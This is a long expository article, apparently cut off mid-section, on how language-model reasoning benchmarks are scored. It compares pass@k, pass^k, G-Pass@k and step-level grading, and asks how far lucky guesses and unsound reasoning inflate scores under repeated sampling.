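# Should AI reasoning benchmarks score the steps or eventual success under repeated sampling?

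## What a benchmark score counts, and what it takes to have an ability

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of problems, most often in mathematics, science or programming, that researchers use to test how well a language model reasons. Most benchmarks grade only the final answer, because a program can check it easily. A model rarely responds to the same problem the same way twice, so whoever runs the benchmark has to choose how many attempts it gets and how to combine the results into one score. One common method gives credit for a problem if any of many attempts is right. Critics say this mistakes luck for ability, and that a benchmark should score how consistently a model succeeds, or whether its steps are sound.

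One problem shows how much a model's score can depend on whether a benchmark grades the steps or eventual success. Suppose a model is asked for the remainder when 7<sup>100</sup> is divided by 5. The answer is 1, because 7 leaves remainder 2, 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 leaves remainder 1, and 100 is a multiple of 4. The model makes ten attempts, each a complete response. Six of them, including the first, end in a wrong number, and four end in 1. One of those four contains the derivation above. In the other three, the model misstates a theorem of Fermat's and asserts that every power of 7 leaves remainder 1. That is false, since 7 itself leaves 2, but it gives the right answer here.

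| Scoring rule | Usual name | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | single-run accuracy | 0 |
| Average over the ten attempts | pass@1 | 0.4 |
| At least one of ten correct | pass@k, with k = 10 | 1 |
| All ten correct | pass^k, with k = 10 | 0 |
| Average, counting only correct answers with sound steps | step-level scoring | 0.1 |
| At least one correct answer with sound steps | CoT-Pass@k, when a language model grades the steps | 1 |

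The model is the same in every row. A benchmark averages such scores over all its problems, and the gaps between rows remain. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding systems ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. One of them, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% five times out of five. A stronger system, Devstral-2, solved 49.1% five times out of five, nearly as many as DeepSWE-preview solved at least once. In short-answer mathematics, where the scores also don't count the steps, the model in *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) got 27.9% by single attempts on the 2024 AIME, a 30-question American competition, and 56.7% when any of eight attempts could count.

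### Why attempts differ, and who grades them

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary; the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the next computation starts from there. This drawing is what "sampling" means. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous it is. In the form that Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, give, a temperature *T* turns the model's probability *p* for the next token *x<sub>t</sub>* into

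$$p_T(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})^{1/T}}{\sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x_{<t})^{1/T}}$$

where *x<sub>&lt;t</sub>* stands for all the text so far. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves them alone, a temperature of 0.5 moves them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 to about 0.67 and 0.33. At temperature 0 the software always takes the likeliest token.

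Attempts at temperature 0 can differ, although in principle they should be identical. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one model's score at temperature 0 ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% over ten runs. Engineers at Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), trace most of this variation to the server. The number of requests it processes together varies with the load, which slightly changes the results of the arithmetic. In the coding runs, such slight differences were enough that two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and ended up pursuing different strategies.

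Temperature can also change the score. DeepSWE-preview, running inside a simple supporting program, solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2 showed no significant difference. Providers fix the temperature for many reasoning models, so evaluators can't choose it. The benchmark *GIM* (2026) accepts the default and averages five runs. Averaging matters most on small tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that pass@1 from a single run had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points across random seeds, and on a 30-question test one extra correct answer adds about 3 points.

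A model usually writes out intermediate steps before its answer. This text is called the reasoning chain, or chain of thought. Each token depends on the earlier ones, so an early mistake can carry through to the answer. The chain is also the only part of an attempt that an outside reader can use to check whether the answer follows from any reasoning.

Benchmarks use two kinds of grader, checkers and judges. A checker is a program that accepts or rejects an attempt: an answer key for a short-answer question, a set of unit tests for code, or a proof assistant such as Lean for mathematics in a formal language. An answer key checks only the final answer, whereas a proof assistant verifies every inference. Most solutions are written in ordinary prose, which proof assistants can't check, so evaluators use a judge, a language model asked to decide whether a solution or a step is correct. The judge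 instructions printed in *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) include one version that asks for a verdict on the whole solution, another that adds a list of errors to look for, such as circular reasoning, and a third that asks about one step at a time.

Researchers often use AI judges where flawed reasoning can most easily produce the right answer. Every AIME answer is an integer, which a model can guess, so *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025), which drew 1,024 attempts per question at each nonzero temperature, had GPT-5 check the reasoning chains against human solutions. Researchers disagree about whether judges are good enough for this. *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (2025), which introduces the olympiad benchmark OlymMATH, argues that judges, like answer keys, miss shortcuts, and provides Lean versions of problems instead.

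### Two things that "luck" can mean

In the example of the ten attempts, someone might call the model lucky for two different reasons. It found the valid derivation only once, and it got the right answer three times from a false theorem. The valid derivation is a rare success, in which the reasoning is good but the model seldom repeats it. The other three are unsound successes, which are correct answers that a model reaches by a guess or by invalid reasoning. How often a model succeeds and whether its reasoning is sound can vary independently, which gives four cases.

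| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Success is rare | A valid derivation that the model seldom repeats. Pass@k with a large k gives credit, and so does step-level scoring if the valid attempt is among those graded. Consistency measures give almost none. | A stray guess, or two slips that cancel. Pass@k with a large k gives credit. Consistency measures give almost none, and step-level scoring gives none. |
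| Success is regular | A dependable skill. Every measure gives credit. | A shortcut that the model applies each time and that happens to fit the problem. Every measure gives credit except step-level scoring. |

A model may rarely succeed by valid reasoning simply because a problem is long. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that gets each of five independent steps right 30% of the time, and so completes the whole chain with probability 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or about once in 400 attempts. With a large enough k, pass@k will detect such a success, but it will equally detect a wild guess that is right once in 400 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that when k is large, the measure mostly records whether the success rate is above zero.

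Consistency measures remove both. Pass^k, which *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes as the counterpart of pass@k, requires all k attempts to succeed. Cover@τ is the share of problems on which the success rate is at least τ. Wang and colleagues use a similar threshold to define capability. They count a problem as within a model's capability only if the success rate is at least 0.125, or one success in eight attempts on average, and they say that this separates stable capability from "lucky guesses". But the threshold only separates frequent successes from infrequent ones, so it excludes a valid proof that turns up 5% of the time and accepts a false theorem that leads to the right answer 30% of the time.

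Unsound successes take many forms. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had four annotators read correct answers from a small model whose training had rewarded final answers only, and sorted the faults into six kinds:

- The model checks a few cases and declares a general rule (21 instances).
- It makes an error that the question happens to erase, such as finding −5 for 5 when the question asks for the absolute value (15).
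- It skips a precondition, such as dividing by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero (34).
- It assumes something convenient and true but unproven, for instance that the triangle of largest area is equilateral (18).
- It benefits from a numerical coincidence, as when someone cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 (22).
- It jumps from muddled working to the correct result, which the researchers call a "miracle step" (21).

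These faults vary in seriousness. Many teachers would take off a point for failing to check that *x* is not zero, the most common fault on the list, while a miracle step contains no derivation to mark. The number of correct answers found to have unsound reasoning will therefore depend on how strict the grader is. The same kinds of fault also appear in solutions with wrong answers. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) lists generalising from examples and trial and error among the flaws of failed olympiad solutions. Assuming symmetry gives the right area for the triangle, but in an OlymMATH problem it led a model to answer 3081 instead of 2625.

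A shortcut of this kind can be consistent. Someone who always cancels matching digits will get 16/64 right on every attempt, so repeating that question won't expose the method, though asking about 12/24 would. Recalling a memorised answer works similarly. When Mang and colleagues made their model answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its top 64 candidates for at least 33% of problems on each of four benchmarks. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the correct one about 6% of the time. The correct answer was among the top 64 for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other faults. The researchers infer that memorisation is a likely contributor, which is consistent with these figures but not proved by them.

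Larger models also reach correct answers through faulty reasoning, but less often. On 32 questions that the small model had only ever answered correctly through faulty reasoning, the faults annotators had identified also appeared in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini, both released in 2025. Mang and colleagues chose these questions because they lend themselves to shortcuts, so the rates would presumably be lower on an ordinary benchmark.

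Step-level scoring, by contrast, checks whether a proof is valid but not how reliably the model can produce it. One valid proof passes even if the model would produce it only once in 400 tries.

### When a success shows an ability

Philosophers have debated for decades whether a fluke shows an ability. In a 1975 example from Anthony Kenny, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a hopeless darts player hits the bull once in a lifetime and cannot repeat it. Kenny concludes that the player lacks the ability to hit the bull. He also points out that anyone can pick a card that is red or black from a face-down pack, but nobody can pick a red one on request. A model that ends every AIME attempt with some integer is in much the same position as the card-picker. On Romy Jaster's more recent account, someone has an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion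 of the relevant situations in which they intend to. Cover@τ uses nearly the same test, since it also sets a threshold on the proportion of successes.

Mandelkern (2024) rejects Kenny's verdict in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, using the example of Susie, a five-year-old who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. Asked for the chance that she will be able to hit it at 3 pm, we would naturally say 0.1%. If ability required control, which Susie plainly lacks, the answer should be zero. Mandelkern concludes that anyone who tries to do something and succeeds was able to do it. Boylan, in *Does Success Entail Ability?*, finds this principle appealing, since after a fluke we do concede that the player was able to make that throw, but rejects it. If a dartboard is divided into a million tiny regions, a player who never misses the board is certain to hit one of them, yet it would be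 an incredible boast for that player to say beforehand, "there is a certain point that I can hit."

The dispute matters less for benchmarks than it seems, because it concerns one throw at one time. People usually want to learn from a benchmark whether a model has the general ability to solve problems of a certain kind, and Mandelkern grants that a single success does not show a general ability.

The account closest to that use comes from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin. As *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) restates it, a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Reliability means success across a range of problems, not only on repeats of one. "Trying" means that the task itself best explains the output, and it doesn't require an inner life. Harding and Sharadin suggest testing for it by altering the question. If the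 exponent in the opening example changes from 100 to 101, the correct remainder becomes 2, but a model that relies on the false theorem will still answer 1. Their definition therefore rules out both kinds of luck, since rare successes aren't reliable and a model that uses an unsound shortcut isn't "trying" to do the task.

The opposing view is that one valid success shows the model already has the ability, which only needs to be elicited. This view underlies much use of pass@k. For example, *AGPO* (2026), a paper on a training method, treats one correct solution within the sampling budget as marking the model's "reasoning capability boundary". Nordby (2025) states the asymmetry behind this view in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*. Eliciting a capability with a prompt can show that the capability exists, while failing to elicit it may only mean that the prompt was wrong.

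Karan and Du supply the best evidence for this view. They took models that had not had reinforcement learning for reasoning and changed only the sampling. Their procedure repeatedly picks a point in a response, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or discards the new version according to the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions. With one final response per problem, this nearly matched reinforcement learning on a mathematics benchmark and beat it on a programming one. The result is telling because the sampler used only the model's own probabilities, without an answer key. When an evaluator draws a thousand attempts and uses a key to pick out the right one, part of the knowledge comes from the key. Given enough attempts, even a program that emits random tokens would "solve" any problem this way.

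On this view, the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Harding and Sharadin require reliable success under some set of conditions, but they leave the prompt and the sampling method open. A rare valid success is then a reason to look for conditions that make it regular, and the ability claim holds if someone finds them. There is no agreement on how long to look. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that there is always some further way to improve performance, and proposes matching the effort a motivated bad actor would make. That is a sensible standard for judging how dangerous a model is, but it fits poorly when the model is a homework tutor.

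Anyone who proposes a score therefore has to say whether it measures frequency, soundness, a mixture of the two, or something else, and for what purpose that is the right thing to know.

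## Pass@k: how it is computed and how lucky answers raise it

Pass@k depends only on how often a model's attempts pass the checker. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *k* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A benchmark's score is the average of this value over its problems. This average is mathematically the same as coverage, as *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) points out, though the term "coverage" is usually used when the number of attempts is large.

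Pass@k comes from code generation. Researchers used to score a generated program by how closely its text resembled a reference solution, but two correct programs can look very different. In 2019, Kulal and colleagues, who were turning pseudocode into programs, ran unit tests instead and counted a problem as solved if any of *k* programs passed. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) made the measure standard in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They wrote 164 small Python problems, called HumanEval, with an average of 7.7 tests each. OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. Chen and colleagues allowed many attempts because programmers also work by trying things and fixing them until the tests pass.

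"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" reports Codex's chance of solving three of the HumanEval problems in a single attempt as 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. For these probabilities, the formula gives the following values.

| Chance per attempt | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.99 |

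With a thousand attempts, a problem that the model solves once in 200 tries scores almost the same as one it nearly always solves.

### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

Nobody knows *p* in advance, so evaluators estimate pass@k from a sample. The simplest way is to draw exactly *k* attempts per problem and record whether any passed. This is right on average but noisy, because each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1. Chen and colleagues draw a larger number *n* of attempts (200 in their case), count the *c* that are correct, and compute

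$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The bottom of the fraction is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*, and the top is the number of ways to choose *k* failed attempts. Suppose 3 of 10 attempts are correct and *k* is 5. There are 252 groups of five attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917.

Putting the observed success rate of 0.3 straight into the first formula underestimates pass@5 on average. Here it gives 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup> = 0.832. This is like drawing five times from the ten attempts and putting each one back, so the same failure can count twice. Two tosses of a fair coin show the error. The true chance of at least one head is 0.75. Using the observed rate of heads, the first formula gives 0 for no heads, 0.75 for one head and 1 for two heads. These cases have probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so the average estimate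 is 0.625. The formula with the fraction gives 0 for no heads and 1 otherwise, so its average is the correct 0.75.

The same holds for any *n* and *p*. Every group of *k* attempts is a fair trial of *k* attempts, which fails completely with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, and the fraction is the average over all such groups. Chen and colleagues found that the tempting method still has some error even when *n* is more than five times *k*. This error shrinks as *n* grows, so a model can appear to improve only because someone sampled it more.

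An estimate that is right on average can still be far off for a single problem. If none of 200 attempts is correct, the estimate of pass@100 is 0. But a problem with *p* = 0.015 will produce 200 failures in a row about 5% of the time, and its true pass@100 is 0.78.

The best temperature also depends on *k*. For one mid-sized Codex model, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one of them has to be right. Scores at two values of *k* may therefore come from the same model run at two different temperatures.

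Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of *k* samples, picked by an oracle that knows the unit tests. They also tried a method that a user without tests could apply, choosing the attempt to which the model assigned the highest average log-probability per token. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt and 77.5% when any of 100 could count. It solved 44.5% when log-probability decided which of the 100 counted, so most of the gain came from having the tests.

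### What guessing alone would score

Guessing alone can produce a high score, because pass@k tends to 1 as *k* grows whenever *p* is above zero. A program that picks an AIME answer at random from the 1,000 possible ones is right with probability 0.001. Given 1,024 attempts per question, the number used in the temperature study described earlier, it would find the right answer 64% of the time, or on about 19 of the 30 questions. If only 30 answers were possible, 100 attempts would include the right one 97% of the time.

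| Possible answers | 8 guesses | 32 guesses | 100 guesses | 1,024 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 57% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 24% | 66% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 3% | 10% | 64% |

Some researchers respond by keeping *k* small, but no single *k* is safe for every benchmark. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, warn that a very large *k* gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach a correct answer by luck. They recommend values between 2 and 32 and use 32. That seems reasonable for AIME, where 32 random guesses per question would solve about one question in 30. But they also use pass@32 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, where 32 random guesses would almost always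 include the right letter. Their best model scored 84.85%, which is lower than random guessing would score.

A trained model scored below random guessing, which can happen because models don't guess uniformly. They often repeat the same wrong answer, which lowers pass@k. When they do guess, they may favour answers that are common in such tests, which raises it. So the table gives a baseline for comparison, but the actual share of lucky answers has to come from experiments.

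Guessing also matters more when the model rarely solves a problem by valid reasoning. Suppose an attempt reaches the right answer by valid reasoning with probability *v* and by unsound reasoning with probability *g*, so that *p* = *v* + *g*. The unsound share of correct answers is then *g*/(*v* + *g*). Let *g* be 0.01. If *v* is 0.3, about one correct answer in 31 is unsound, and pass@100 would be close to 1 even without the unsound answers. If *v* is 0.0001, 99% of correct answers are unsound, and they raise pass@100 from 1% to 64%. Problems that a model solves only when *k* is large mostly have a small *v*, and a correct answer is most likely to be luck when *v* is small.

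### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) made coverage a research topic in its own right. The title refers to the idea that monkeys typing for an unlimited time would produce any text. The study used five tasks that require quite different outputs.

| Task | What an attempt must produce | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | A number | Answer key |
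| MATH (competition problems) | A number or short expression | Answer key |
| MiniF2F-MATH (competition problems stated formally) | A proof in Lean | Proof assistant |
| CodeContests (competitive programming) | A Python program | Hidden test cases |
| SWE-bench Lite (real software issues) | A change to an existing codebase | The project's unit tests |

On the first four tasks, the researchers drew 10,000 attempts per problem from two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On SWE-bench Lite, where attempts cost more, they drew 250 from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct. Coverage rose steadily with more attempts on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite it rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model also solved more issues for less money than one attempt with GPT-4o (29.6% for \$10.80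 in total, compared with 24% for \$39).

Very small models improved the most. Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of 128 MATH problems on an average attempt and 57% when one correct answer in 10,000 attempts was enough. Gemma-2B's score on CodeContests rose from 0.02% to 7.1%.

Brown and colleagues found that for most models and tasks a simple curve describes the growth of coverage *c* with the number of attempts:

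$$c \approx \exp(a k^b)$$

Both *a* and *b* are fitted to the data, and they are negative when coverage rises towards 1. A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench figures, 15.9% at one attempt and 56% at 250, has *a* ≈ −1.84 and *b* ≈ −0.21. It gives 27% at five attempts, fairly close to the measured 29.6%. Going from 250 attempts to 500 would add only about 5 percentage points. Curves of this form fit less closely than the scaling laws of training do, and they fit poorly for the smaller Llama model on the Lean problems.

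The chance that any single problem remains unsolved falls exponentially with the number of attempts, much faster than this curve suggests. The benchmark score improves more slowly because the problems differ in difficulty. The model solves the easy ones in the first few attempts, so later gains have to come from problems that each attempt has only a tiny chance of solving.

The number of attempts can change whether a family of models seems to have a ceiling. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted curves to the GSM8K scores of Pythia models trained with increasing amounts of compute. With one attempt per problem, the fitted curve levels off at a score that more training would not raise. By about 100 attempts, the plateau is gone. These scores count only final answers, so the curves can't show how much of the change comes from better reasoning and how much from extra chances to guess.

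Coverage measures the share of problems that someone with a perfect checker could solve. Brown and colleagues also tested three ways of choosing one answer without the answer key: taking the most common answer, taking the answer that a separate scoring model rated highest, and holding a vote weighted by those ratings. When the number of attempts per problem on MATH increased from 100 to 10,000, the smaller Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the best result from any of the three methods rose from 40.50% to 41.41%.

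A gap of 57 points can have two causes. The rare correct attempts may contain good reasoning that the selection methods are too crude to find. A majority vote, for example, will always discard a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts. Or the model may have written nonsense and guessed right, in which case there is no good reasoning to find. To check for this, the researchers read 105 of the smaller Llama model's reasoning chains, all from attempts at GSM8K problems that matched the answer key.

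| Share of attempts matching the key | Problems in this range | Chains read | Valid | Invalid | Wrong answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 5 | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 10 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 29 | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 84 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

This is real evidence against the view that rare successes are mostly luck. On the problems that the model seldom solved and that had a correct key, 11 of 12 chains were valid. It is also a small sample, covering four such problems, and a success rate of just under 10% isn't very rare. GSM8K is easy enough for this model that there were hardly any harder cases to read. The check therefore says little about a success that turns up once in 5,000 attempts at a competition problem. (Yue and colleagues later did similar hand checks in the dispute over reinforcement learning, which has its own section below.)

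The three remaining chains belong to a problem whose official answer is wrong. Over repeated attempts, the smaller model sometimes gave that wrong answer and got credit for it. The larger model never gave it in 10,000 attempts, and this was the only GSM8K problem for which it never got credit.

### A list of answers that ignores the question

A more direct test of the luck explanation is to measure how many of the same problems can be solved by guessing. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) reused the 128 MATH problems and the recorded attempts from *Large Language Monkeys*. Its baseline ignores the problem and always guesses the *k* most common answers in MATH's training set. The list of guesses begins 2, 1, 3, 6, 5, 4, 8, 0, and 85% of the first hundred are whole numbers. At *k* = 1,000, the list contains the right answer to 73% of the test problems.

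All eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, did worse than the list, which ignores the question. Pythia-160M's rise from 0.27% to 57% is therefore no evidence of hidden mathematical ability.

For the Llama 3 models the result is different. At 1,000 attempts the smaller one reached 94% and the larger one 97%. Yona and colleagues express the advantage over the list as a share of what the list leaves unsolved:

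$$\frac{c_{\text{model}} - c_{\text{list}}}{1 - c_{\text{list}}}$$

For the larger Llama model this is (0.97 − 0.73)/(1 − 0.73), or about 0.89, so repeated sampling from a good model clearly beats guessing. It is negative for the Pythia models.

To test how many of those samples the good models needed, Yona and colleagues took ten answers from each model and filled the other 990 places from the list. With the larger Llama model, this mixture reached 91%, compared with 97% for a thousand real attempts. With the smaller one, it reached 87%, compared with 94%. At *k* = 100, the mixture matched the smaller model's own score of 83%. They suggest that models either know the answer or can't do much better than an informed guess.

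The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. The list never offers the same answer twice, while a model often repeats itself, so the comparison favours the list, as they acknowledge. More importantly, the mixture shows only that guessing could account for most of what the later attempts added, not that it did. A list that happens to contain 12 and a model that derives 12 on its 400th attempt get the same credit, and someone has to read the derivation to tell them apart.

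Yona and colleagues did this for ten correct answers from Pythia-12B, the best of the models that lost to the list, and nine of the ten chains were wrong. In one question, two cyclists start 13 miles apart and ride towards each other, and the model has to find how far one of them had gone when they met. It multiplies 2 by 5 for no stated reason, gets 10 = 4*x*, and concludes that *x* is 5. The right answer is 5 miles, but 10 = 4*x* gives *x* = 2.5. In another chain, the model miscopies √26 as √27, which happens not to change the result. The one sound chain is a single multiplication, for a runner who covers 9 metres a second for 12 seconds.

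They present this as a reply to the earlier hand check, in which over 90% of the chains were valid. The two results are compatible because Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a much stronger model than Pythia-12B, and GSM8K is much easier than MATH, so *v* was large for Llama on GSM8K and close to zero for Pythia on MATH. Neither group examined the case that people now argue about most, in which a strong model succeeds very rarely on a hard problem.

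### Problems that sampling misses

Sampling can also make a model look weaker than it is, because when *k* is small, the model may fail every attempt at a problem it can solve. If it solves a problem a quarter of the time, it will fail all six of six attempts about 18% of the time. At Wang and colleagues' capability threshold, a success rate of 0.125, that rises to about 45%. This also affects training, because many pipelines discard or down-weight problems that no attempt solves.

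Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Hard or Just Unreached?*, argue that sampling has a more persistent limitation than this, because it can miss correct answers that a model is able to reach. They gave four open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, six sampled attempts at each of 1,000 problems from GSM8K and from MATH. The models failed to solve 5.1% to 8.3% of the GSM8K problems and 28.7% to 43.5% of the MATH problems. The researchers then made six more runs at each problem without random sampling. In one, the model took the likeliest token at every step. In the other five, they also overwrote part of the model's internal state at the end of the question, for instance with zeros or random numbers, which led it to reason differently. At least one of the six runs reached the right answer for 10.3% to 22.9% of the problems that sampling had missed.

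The model could clearly solve some of these problems. One is to count the ways to arrange ten coloured plates around a circular table so that the two green ones are not adjacent. All six samples from a small Qwen model were wrong, but its greedy run, which took the most likely token at each step, reached the correct answer, 756 − 168 = 588. An evaluator who looked only at the samples would have judged this problem too hard for the model.

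It is less clear that sampling itself tends to miss particular problems. The natural comparison is with six more samples on the same problems, which would also solve some of them. The study also covered MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and its figures there allow part of this comparison. One model failed 322 of the 1,000 questions in six samples and 277 in nine, so three more samples solved 45 of the 322. Six runs without sampling solved 93, roughly twice as many with twice as many runs. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing helps both methods.

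Zhou and colleagues also ran a fairer test that kept the total number of runs the same and replaced one sample with one edited run. On average this solved 1.66 more problems per 1,000, but it didn't help on four of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. They took at most nine samples per problem, so they can't say whether 50 or 100 samples would have closed the gap. Five of their six extra runs come from a model with an altered internal state, and they say these runs don't show what the unaltered model would do in normal use.

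Some of the recovered answers may also be lucky, because the study checked them only against an answer key. One of its three worked examples is a GSM8K question about the difference between two people's hourly wages. As the study prints the question, all the wages are between \$10 and about \$12.50, but the answer key gives the difference as \$20. Two of the edited runs reached \$20, and the study counted them as recoveries even though no sound reasoning leads from those wages to that answer.

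Still, even without a theory of blind spots, zero successes in a handful of attempts is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, just as one success in 10,000 is weak evidence that it can.

### The answer space and the checker

How much luck pass@k contains depends mostly on two features of the benchmark: how many answers are possible, and how much the checker examines.

The Pythia models did much better on MATH than on CodeContests because MATH problems have fewer possible answers. On MATH, where a short number is often enough, 10,000 attempts raised the smallest models' scores a lot. On CodeContests, none of the Pythia models solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia had seen too little code in training. That is plausible, but a lack of training didn't stop the same models from scoring on MATH, where they could guess. A program is much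 harder to guess because it has to be right in many places at once.

Yona and colleagues found the same effect within a single benchmark when they repeated their experiment on factual questions with Google's Gemini and Gemma 2 models. The list of common answers beat repeated sampling on questions about the position an athlete plays, for which the training set contains only 52 different answers. But repeated sampling did better on questions that ask for the name of someone's child, for which the training set contains 9,608.

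When the checker picks one attempt out of 1,024, it supplies as much information as ten yes-or-no decisions. That is enough to specify any whole number below 1,024, which includes every AIME answer, so at that *k* the answer key can in principle supply the whole answer. Ten decisions would specify only a tiny part of a 50-line program.

A large answer space protects against lucky answers only if the checker examines the whole response, and an answer key checks only the final answer. Unit tests cover more, but faulty ones let wrong programs pass. On the Lean problems, a proof assistant checks the whole proof, so guessed conclusions can't explain a rise in coverage. Given enough attempts, the smaller Llama model beat GPT-4o's single-attempt score on those problems, and every success counted was a valid proof.

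Evaluators who report pass@*k* at a large *k* on a short-answer benchmark should also report the score of a guessing baseline at the same *k*. This would have immediately revealed the role of lucky guessing in the Pythia result. It would not help with the other kind of luck, in which the model finds a valid solution that it seldom repeats.

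## Measures of consistency: how often the same task is solved

When *k* is large, pass@k mostly fails to distinguish occasional success from regular success, and that difference matters a great deal for some kinds of work. For example, if a shop lets a model issue refunds, a correct refund on the third attempt doesn't undo the two wrong ones before it.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench*. It is the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Their benchmark tests agents, which are models that act through software tools. The agent plays a customer-service worker who talks to a customer and looks up and changes records under a written company policy. Another language model plays the customer, so the wording varies between attempts while the customer's goal stays the same. At the end, a program compares the database with the one correct final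 state and checks that the agent's replies contain any information the customer needed.

GPT-4o solved about 61% of the 115 retail tasks on an average attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task on all eight attempts, was about 25%. If every task had a 0.61 chance of success on each independent attempt, pass^8 would have been 0.61<sup>8</sup>, or about 2%. The actual figure was higher because the model solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. The drop from pass@1 to pass^k therefore depends on how unevenly a model's successes are spread across tasks.

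### Two estimates from the same ten attempts

As with pass@k, evaluators don't know *p* and have to estimate the measure from *n* attempts, *c* of which succeed. Yao and colleagues compute the share of all groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes:

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If eight of ten attempts succeed and *k* is 8, the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, because only one of the 45 ways to choose eight attempts out of ten avoids both failures. Plugging the observed success rate into *p<sup>k</sup>* instead gives 0.8<sup>8</sup>, or 16.8%, more than seven times as much.

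A model with a true success rate of 0.8 has a pass^8 of 16.8%. The plug-in estimate, which can count the same success several times, gives this figure when the model succeeds in eight of ten attempts. That match alone doesn't show it is the better of the two methods, because the model won't always succeed exactly eight times in ten. The table shows what each method would report for the possible outcomes.

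| Successes in ten attempts | Chance of this result if *p* = 0.8 | Estimate from groups | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 | 20.1% | 0% | 5.8% |
| 6 or fewer | 12.1% | 0% | 1.7% or less |
| Average over all results | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The estimate from groups is right on average, while the plug-in estimate is much too high. For pass@k, the plug-in estimate is too low instead. But the estimate from groups varies widely, since a single failure in ten attempts lowers it from 100% to 20%, so it is useful only when averaged over many tasks.

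### Thresholds between one success and all

Pass^k is a harsh measure when *k* is large. A model that succeeds 99% of the time will complete 20 attempts without a failure only 82% of the time. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, relaxed the requirement with a threshold τ. Their measure, G-Pass@k, is the chance that at least a share τ of *k* attempts is correct:

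$$\text{G-Pass@}k_\tau = \sum_{j=\lceil \tau k \rceil}^{k} \frac{\binom{c}{j}\binom{n-c}{k-j}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

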